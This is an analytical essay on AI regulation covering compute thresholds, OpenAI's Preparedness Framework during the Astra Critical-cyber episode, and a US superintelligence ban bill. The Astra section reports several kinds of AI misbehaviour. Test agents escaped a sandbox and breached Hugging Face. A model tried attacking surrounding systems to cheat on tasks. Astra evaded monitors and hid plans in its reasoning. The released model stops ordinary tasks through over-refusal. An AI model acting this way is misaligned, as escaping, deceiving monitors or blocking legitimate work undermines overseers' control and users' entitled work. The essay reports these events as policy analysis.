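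Supporters of the Act reply that legal certainty encourages companies to adopt AI. A hospital or bank that knows what the law forbids can buy a product with less fear of being fined later. This is plausible for the more precise bans. A company that wants to sell emotion recognition to employers can read Article 5 and drop the plan, or limit the product to safety uses. The ban on manipulation gives the Lisbon company much less certainty, so it would probably have to pay for legal advice, which a large competitor could afford more easily.

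## Rules triggered by the amount of computing power

The EU AI Act sets a numerical threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models, which avoids the uncertainty of its manipulation ban. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and gives the company that trained it extra duties. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. American rules mostly use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as high.

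Lawmakers use training compute because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. Compute also tends to rise with ability, because for more than a decade developers have made models more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, both of which take more arithmetic. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) criticises such rules. It agrees that compute is easy to define and measure, but argues that it is often a poor proxy for harm because the same model can write children's stories or screen job applicants.

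### Estimating the total before training

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, it must also work backward through the model to determine how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

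Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of training data. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²), or 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 4% below the EU threshold. Another 170 billion tokens would take the model over it.

A company can check how much computation it has used during training by counting chips and hours. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, will perform 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations in about 28 days. The owner of a rented data centre could make roughly the same calculation without seeing the model.

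Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include both methods in an annex, as the "architecture-based" and "hardware-based" approaches. They allow a 30% margin of error, so the company in the example could not be sure whether its model would end up above or below the threshold. This uncertainty doesn't arise for models far from the threshold.

### What each line triggers

The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, issued when no known model had reached that level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other governments had already adopted the number or soon did. South Korean officials took their figure from an American national security memorandum, according to Asia Business Daily.

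California's law applies to any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations on a model, or has started training one and intends to use that many, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York first planned to add a training-cost test, but legislators replaced it with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois followed with a similar law. The table compares these rules with the others that use a compute threshold.

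| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
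| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public report on each new model and reports of serious incidents; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus a filed disclosure statement for the larger developers | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus outside audits for the larger developers | Enacted 2026 |
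| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with further criteria | Safety measures throughout the system's life, with results sent to the government | In force since January 2026 |
| S. 2938, US Senate | 10²⁶ | Compulsory federal testing before release; fines of at least $1 million a day | Proposed September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | 10²⁶, with revenue and spending tests for the heavier duties | Safety frameworks and audits; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Proposed July 2026 |

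Most of these rules require a developer that exceeds the computing threshold to write reports, run tests or notify an official, but then let it continue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes a little closer to a ban, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so any company can meet this condition by filling in a form.

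The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the strictest of these rules. It would forbid anyone to release a model above the computing threshold without joining a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, the developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights. However, the bill gives the department no power to block a model that does badly in the tests. The developer would receive a report on the risks, and Congress would receive recommendations for permanent oversight, which might include licences.

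A company whose model exceeds the EU's computing-power threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using other criteria such as the size of its training data, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to Freshfields. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁵, this fallback threshold is a ninth of the normal one, so a company could take on a provider's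 duties just because the original developer didn't disclose its compute.

### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train the same ability with less computation. If an ability takes T operations to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will take T/gᵗ operations after t years.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated this rate from models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two years and less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after 27 months. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, so the tenfold drop could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. The paper measured performance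 by how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall at a different rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, estimated somewhat faster progress.

EU legislators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023. At the 2024 paper's central rate, a capability that required that much training compute then would require about 4.5 × 10²³ operations now, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

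Two published models show how quickly this can happen. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the EU line. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which equalled or beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests DeepSeek published. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, so the formula counts only those. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU line, so a rule based on compute would have regulated the weaker model more strictly.

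Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure cannot be used as g because it measures the price of running a model to answer questions. That price falls when chips become cheaper or companies cut their prices, neither of which reduces the number of operations in training.

Companies have meanwhile been spending more on each training run, so more models cross a fixed computing threshold every year. A government should raise the threshold if it wants to cover only the few most advanced models, but lower it if it wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability.

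Most political pressure has been to raise the thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have asked for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that it had not committed to doing so. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the responsible official could raise the U.S. threshold but never lower it, even though the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it.

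There is a reasonable case for raising the compute threshold as the most advanced models use more compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the developers with the most compute usually discover a dangerous ability first, and that governments can prepare defences before the ability becomes cheap to develop. This works if the defence exists and people adopt it in time. Software companies can fix the flaws that an advanced model finds, but a country cannot quickly protect everyone against a new biological virus.

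Some legislators have left the computing threshold to later reviews. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, which the legislature would have to enact. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. S. 2938 is harder to update because any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress.

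### Abilities that the count misses

Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that the count mostly leaves out. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Suppose a company uses a model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to write a trillion tokens of worked solutions, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. It then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the solutions, which takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, so the total is 2.6 × 10²⁴. That is far below both thresholds, even though the small model may have learned much of what the large one could do.

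The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the final law dropped that clause. If one company makes both the large model and the distilled one, its safety framework and incident reports will still cover the large one, so the gap matters more when another company distills the model through the developer's public service.

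Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to forecast how much computing power a model will use. After the first stage of training, the developer lets the model attempt problems many times and rewards the successful attempts. This stage once used a small fraction of the total computing power, but xAI reported using about as much for it as for the first stage of its Grok 4 model of July 2025. California and New York explicitly count this stage, but developers often decide how long to continue it by watching the results. A company that uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the first stage may not know until well into the second whether it will add the 4 × 10²⁵ that would bring it under the law. California's law refers to the computing power a developer "intends to use", which helps only if the developer has a firm plan.

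No rule in the table counts the computation that a model performs while people use it. A model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and picks the best. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that developers could often cut training computation about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more computation each time the model is used. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could therefore match one trained with 10²⁶ on some tasks. Users decide how much of this extra computation to buy, so the developer could not add it to the total before release even if a law required it.

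### How many models exceed each line

In July 2026 only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Counts of models above the EU line are less reliable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) attributes a count of more than 30 to Epoch AI, but the same site had given 12 a month earlier. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 by June 2025, so the true number is probably well above 30.

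These counts are partly guesswork because many leading developers keep their training compute secret. OpenAI stopped publishing such details with GPT-4 in 2023. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by university researchers, scores developers on what they make public. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. Some of that drop reflects new and harder questions, but training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least.

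Officials have also struggled to tell which models exceed a computing threshold. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that the South Korean government thought no model anywhere had reached its new threshold. But Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which was already on sale, had taken about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the Korean threshold.

California's law does little to catch a developer that wrongly concludes its model is below the compute threshold. Developers covered by the law must publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute, which determines whether the law applies. A developer that made this mistake would publish nothing, and outsiders would have to notice the missing report. An employee could reveal the error, or a prosecutor could demand records from the company that supplied the chips. EU regulators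 can check more easily because they can require a developer to document its training compute for them.

### Staying just below a threshold

A fixed threshold gives anyone who can stay just below it a reason to do so. The best-known measurement of this effect comes from firms subject to French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees has had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among many other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) counted manufacturing firms by their exact number of employees. In 2000, more than 400 firms had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50. Without the law, the two numbers would have been almost equal.

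The paper estimates that the rules cost companies about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The economy lost more than the cost of the paperwork, because productive firms stayed small and less productive ones kept workers whom the better firms would have hired. The estimated loss is 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust slowly and 0.9% if they adjust fully.

Some of those firms may have been larger than they reported. A 2022 policy brief from the Institut des politiques publiques, a research institute in Paris, compared different official records and concluded that many companies had under-reported their workforce. AI developers could likewise either limit their training or under-report it. One company might stop training at 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and end up with a less capable model, while another might train the more capable model and leave some of its synthetic data out of the calculation.

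No public evidence shows that any developer has deliberately kept a model just below a compute threshold, but this is only weak evidence that none has. Garicano and colleagues could see the gap because France has thousands of firms near the threshold and records of their size. Only a few dozen models lie near 10²⁵, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would blur any cluster. DeepSeek's V3 fell well below the EU threshold, but American export controls had limited the company's supply of chips, which gave it a stronger reason to economise than the threshold did.

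The richest developers also have little incentive to stay below the threshold. California's legislature noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to make it worse to avoid writing a report. Avoidance is more likely from a smaller company whose next model would only just cross the threshold, or under a law such as S. 2938, which would require developers to hand over model weights on request. It would be even more likely under a rule that banned training above the threshold, as some drafts of an international treaty would.

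### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these defects. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself decide what precautions a developer must take. A rough threshold is good enough for a filter, because a developer whose harmless model is caught loses only some time on tests. The developer would lose the whole model if the same threshold triggered a ban.

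South Korea's draft safety notice uses compute as a filter, combining the 10²⁶ threshold with further risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts. The EU's presumption also works as a filter, since a company can contest it. California asks developers above the threshold to assess their own models for dangerous abilities.

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models that fall below it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. Supporters can reply that a threshold need not be the only rule, and that the EU, for example, can also designate smaller models. But officials must first suspect that a particular small model is dangerous.

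SB 1047 had also used a spending test. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The FRONTIER Act applies a spending test to the company instead of the model. Its heaviest duties would fall on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company knows these figures from its accounts, and auditors can check them. The test also counts spending on distillation and reinforcement learning, however the company divides the work between models. But the bill still requires at least one model above 10²⁶ operations, and a small company with a cheap but dangerous model would meet neither condition.

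The other main alternative is to test what the model can do. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), introduced in July 2026, contains no compute figure. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop tests to decide which abilities qualify. At least 21 days before release, the developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to the model, including its weights, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the developer would not need the government's approval to release the model.

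This definition would cover a dangerous distilled model that falls below every compute threshold, and it would not become outdated as training improved. It would also exclude a very large model with no dangerous abilities. But the developer learns whether the bill applies only after paying for the training, and the words "could be modified" mean the developer must predict what other people might do to the model later. Testing the model is also difficult. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single task to measure it against, and that benchmark questions often differ from the work people give it.

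Without a precise published standard, developers can be left unsure which models are covered, as under the federal government's existing voluntary scheme. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit their most advanced models for security tests before release. It sets no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify. By August, Warner and four other Democratic senators had complained of "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Warner's bill would let a board choose the abilities, so developers would face the same uncertainty until the board published its tests.

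## OpenAI's rule for a model of Critical capability, and what happened when one arrived

OpenAI's rule for dangerous models, like the tests in Warner's bill, depends on what a model can do, not how much computing went into it. The company published the rule in December 2023 in its Preparedness Framework, a plan for handling models that could cause catastrophes. The framework's top level, Critical, described abilities that no model had at the time. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it released the model to the public less than four weeks later.

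### The promise in 2023 and in 2025

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways, one involving zero-day exploits (working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) and the other involving whole operations against hardened (well-defended) targets. The table compares the first version of the framework, from OpenAI (2023), with its replacement, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

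| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day test | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help | The model can do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Operations test | The model can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal | Same |
| What must stop | Further development of a model whose risk is still Critical after safeguards, except work to make it safer | "Further development" |
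| When it can resume | Once safeguards bring the risk down to High | Once OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to Medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The new zero-day test made Critical easier to reach. No tester could show that a model can break into all software, so under the old wording OpenAI could have kept saying that its models didn't meet that test. The new wording requires only "many", though the framework doesn't say how many.

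The condition for resuming work became looser in one respect. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI had to reduce the risk itself by one level. The 2025 rule requires a halt only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, although another passage requires safeguards that work during development. OpenAI had written a security standard for High, the level below, but none for Critical. Read literally, the rule would therefore require OpenAI to halt development of its first Critical model until it had written that standard. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the revision, took the Critical level to mean "do not train further", with deletion of the model as a last resort.

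The 2025 revision also narrowed the list of dangers. The first version treated a model as Critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems under the security then in place. The revision moved self-replication to a list of research topics that trigger no halt, and dropped persuasion. Another new clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision divided safety experts and that some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

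Both versions leave the final decision to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints the group's members and can act without it. The board of directors can reverse the leadership's decisions.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and had lowered their usual safeguards for the test. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, puts the delay at nearly two weeks.

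Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The halt for Critical models did not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had rated it High. The framework required safeguards against a High model misbehaving in "large-scale internal deployment", but a test is arguably not a deployment. A model below the Critical threshold had helped cause the kind of harm the framework was meant to prevent.

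OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. These measures stopped some of Astra's training, although Astra had not been involved in the breach.

Separately, on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff therefore had to pause any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and automated monitors would check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent.

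On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A significant number of projects were still paused, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold, and the company said it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching thresholds its drafters had only imagined.

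The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September with restrictions. General users could have Astra check their code for security flaws, but it would not write exploits for them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers received the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to give other security professionals access later.

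At the end of the month, OpenAI pulled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1, over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). This suggests that the company would still delay a product, but it does not show that the framework was the reason.

### Whether Astra met the definition

OpenAI's main evidence came from two long experiments on widely used software, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. In one experiment, Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In the other, it started from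 an ordinary user's account and took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

A browser and an operating system are important targets, but two successes are weak evidence that a model can succeed against "many" critical systems. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws, but it had no success against fully hardened targets and failed all seven of the hardest problems.

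Irregular also gave the models ten longer attack exercises, which are more relevant to the operations test. Astra completed nine of them at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed six. Astra's average success rate was 59%, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's.

Irregular worked in isolated environments without public internet access. OpenAI didn't say in its summary of the results whether Irregular agreed with the Critical rating. Still, the rating looks reasonable, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to choose a lower one.

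### Which steps the rule required

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the August slowdown as required by the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, likewise concludes that OpenAI's steps followed its rules. That is true of the extra safeguards, which the framework requires during development for any model that has reached Critical or is forecast to, whether or not the company plans to release it.

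The rule's main instruction, though, was to halt, and OpenAI only slowed down. On a strict reading of the rule, an engineer who wanted to continue training Astra on 8 August would have had to wait until the company had specified a Critical standard. The policy OpenAI announced allowed training to continue at once in a sufficiently isolated and monitored environment.

OpenAI could argue that the halt applies only to models that have reached Critical, and that in August it merely could not rule out that its model had. But OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 that it had treated earlier models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. Its better defence is that the list of controls it issued on 7 August was the missing standard. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish such a standard, have outsiders approve it, or wait after writing it, so a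 company can satisfy the rule in a day.

The Critical rule did not require the two-week pause in training. OpenAI attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach, and would presumably have paused even if Astra had been a weaker model. The hold on the largest run was due to both the breach and Astra's capabilities. OpenAI had already resumed that run, its most important paused project, when it formally declared Astra Critical.

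An expansion of monitoring can be traced to the rule with more confidence. After the breach, OpenAI required monitoring whenever its strongest models used tools in training or tests. On 7 August, because of the possible Critical rating, it extended the requirement to every internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

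The new security requirements also held up legitimate research. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and gave safety projects priority in the move to secure systems. Customers lost some lawful uses as well. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the release version can mistake ordinary tasks for hacking and stop them, including work unrelated to security. People who defend computer networks had to wait for functions they could have used to find flaws before criminals did. OpenAI has published no figures showing how much useful work these safeguards prevented.

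### Who decides that the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI's case for the release rests mostly on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where people or programs tried to trick each model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also recreated the incentive behind the July breach by giving the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Filters and monitors add protection when customers use Astra.

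These are large improvements over an older model, but that comparison cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the framework's test. Astra still complied with about one in 12 of the trick requests before the filters were applied. It is also harder to supervise. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Six days after the release, the company added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

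The Safety Advisory Group recommended the release and the leadership agreed, based on an internal report that is only partly public. Irregular and other outsiders tested the model, but nobody outside OpenAI ruled on whether the company had kept its promise. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which had assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

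Sanders and Casar, announcing their bill, complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised to stop but had taken no "meaningful steps to back up these words". That goes too far in OpenAI's case, since it did pause work and restrict a product. Critics also object more broadly that a company can rewrite a rule when it becomes inconvenient, and this is harder to dismiss. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its rule that it would release only models rated Medium risk or below. Two months later it announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

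However, OpenAI did not change the definition of Critical to avoid applying it to Astra. In September it still used the April 2025 wording. Its failure was in not updating the framework sooner. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical, but it announced a rewrite only after Astra had come close. It does not appear to have published a new version since. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its current safeguards, from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release.

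There is a fair argument for letting a company revise its own rule. The people who wrote about Critical models in 2023 had never tested one, and their first definition was nearly unusable because it covered all software. A company that could never correct its framework would probably promise less. OpenAI could still have an independent body approve changes, or apply a new version only to models whose training had not yet begun, but its framework includes neither protection.

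### Anthropic's and Meta's promises to stop

Anthropic made its promise three months before OpenAI, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced beyond its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A pause therefore depended on how dangerous a model was relative to the company's precautions, and Anthropic could avoid one by improving those precautions in time.

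It could also avoid one by lowering the requirement. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. About a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic considered the excluded threat a small part of the risk, but at release it had to meet an easier standard than the one it had published before.

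In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. The third version of its policy commits it to publishing safety goals and regular reports on risk. Anthropic would consider a delay mainly if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that a careful company that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones. This may be correct, but the same argument applied in 2023, and a promise that depends on competitors' behaviour gives outsiders much less to rely on.

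Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was the bluntest of the three. Meta would "stop development" if a model reached the company's own critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of a new biological weapon. The word "uniquely" makes the rule easy to avoid, because a company can nearly always point to another model or method that might have served the same purpose. Meta issued a revised framework under a different name in 2026, and the company is not known to have stopped a model under either version.

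OpenAI's promise had the clearest trigger of the three, since it described specific feats that a tester could watch a model perform. Anthropic's and Meta's triggers depended more on the company's opinion of its own precautions or of the alternatives available to an attacker.

### Legal force of a published framework

A voluntary promise usually has no legal force, but California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also must not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

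It therefore matters which document counts as the framework, and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework. It repeats the 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability, under the name Tier 3, but its sections on risk levels and safeguards do not repeat the instruction to halt development. They say that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve continued development where the risk is acceptable. The promise to halt appears in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

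The attorney general could argue that the two documents should be read together, because OpenAI wrote that they jointly describe its practices. OpenAI would reply that it had clearly said which one fulfilled its legal duty. A case about a false statement might be easier to win, because if OpenAI had announced a pause and secretly continued training, it would not matter which document contained the promise.

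European law goes further on paper. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The AI Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risks to assess and reduce them, whether or not it signed the code. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI's announcement about Astra.

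Under the code, a company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can examine them and disagree. Because the Commission would be enforcing the Act's general duties, it could act against a dangerous model even if the company had never promised to halt. This also means it could not penalise a company merely for breaking a promise that went beyond those duties. Neither the Commission nor California's attorney general is publicly known to have used these powers over Astra.

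SB 53 may also discourage strong promises. A developer that puts a promise to halt into its legally required framework risks a penalty if it later hesitates to halt, a much greater risk than if it had promised only to assess and report. OpenAI kept the two documents separate, which is consistent with that incentive, although it had published its promise to halt long before the law existed.

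## The US bill to ban artificial superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop work on models that were too dangerous, but each kept the right to decide which models those were. The bill would take that decision away from them. Sanders's office quoted those promises three weeks before the bill's introduction and said that the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words".

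The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and any system that shows one of several warning signs. It would also stop work on the most advanced models until a new government department had written rules for them.

### What the bill forbids

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). One definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' earlier summary was broader because it included systems that only matched people across "a broad range" of tasks.

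Whether a model meets the first definition depends on which humans and tasks a court chooses. Suppose testers give a model 20 kinds of mental work, from tax advice to proving theorems. It beats the average adult at 18 of them, the average professional in each field at 12, and the best specialist at four. The model is superintelligent by the first two comparisons but not by the third. The testers could also change the result by adding more kinds of programming, which models do well, or more kinds of work that models do badly.

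Nobody can safely run a full test of whether a model meets the second definition. Testers can watch a model break into a practice network or try to copy itself, but a jury would have to infer from these partial tests whether the model could disempower humanity.

The bill also bans systems with precursor abilities, because a finished superintelligence might be hard to recognise or stop. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to an article critical of the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill lists six such characteristics. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify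 the system's own functions. When announcing the bill, the sponsors also wanted to ban systems that could subvert a shutdown command.

Under the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one precursor. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system, so a laboratory could not avoid the ban by keeping a model for its own researchers. "Fund" could cover investors, and "possess" could cover anyone who has downloaded such a model to a home computer.

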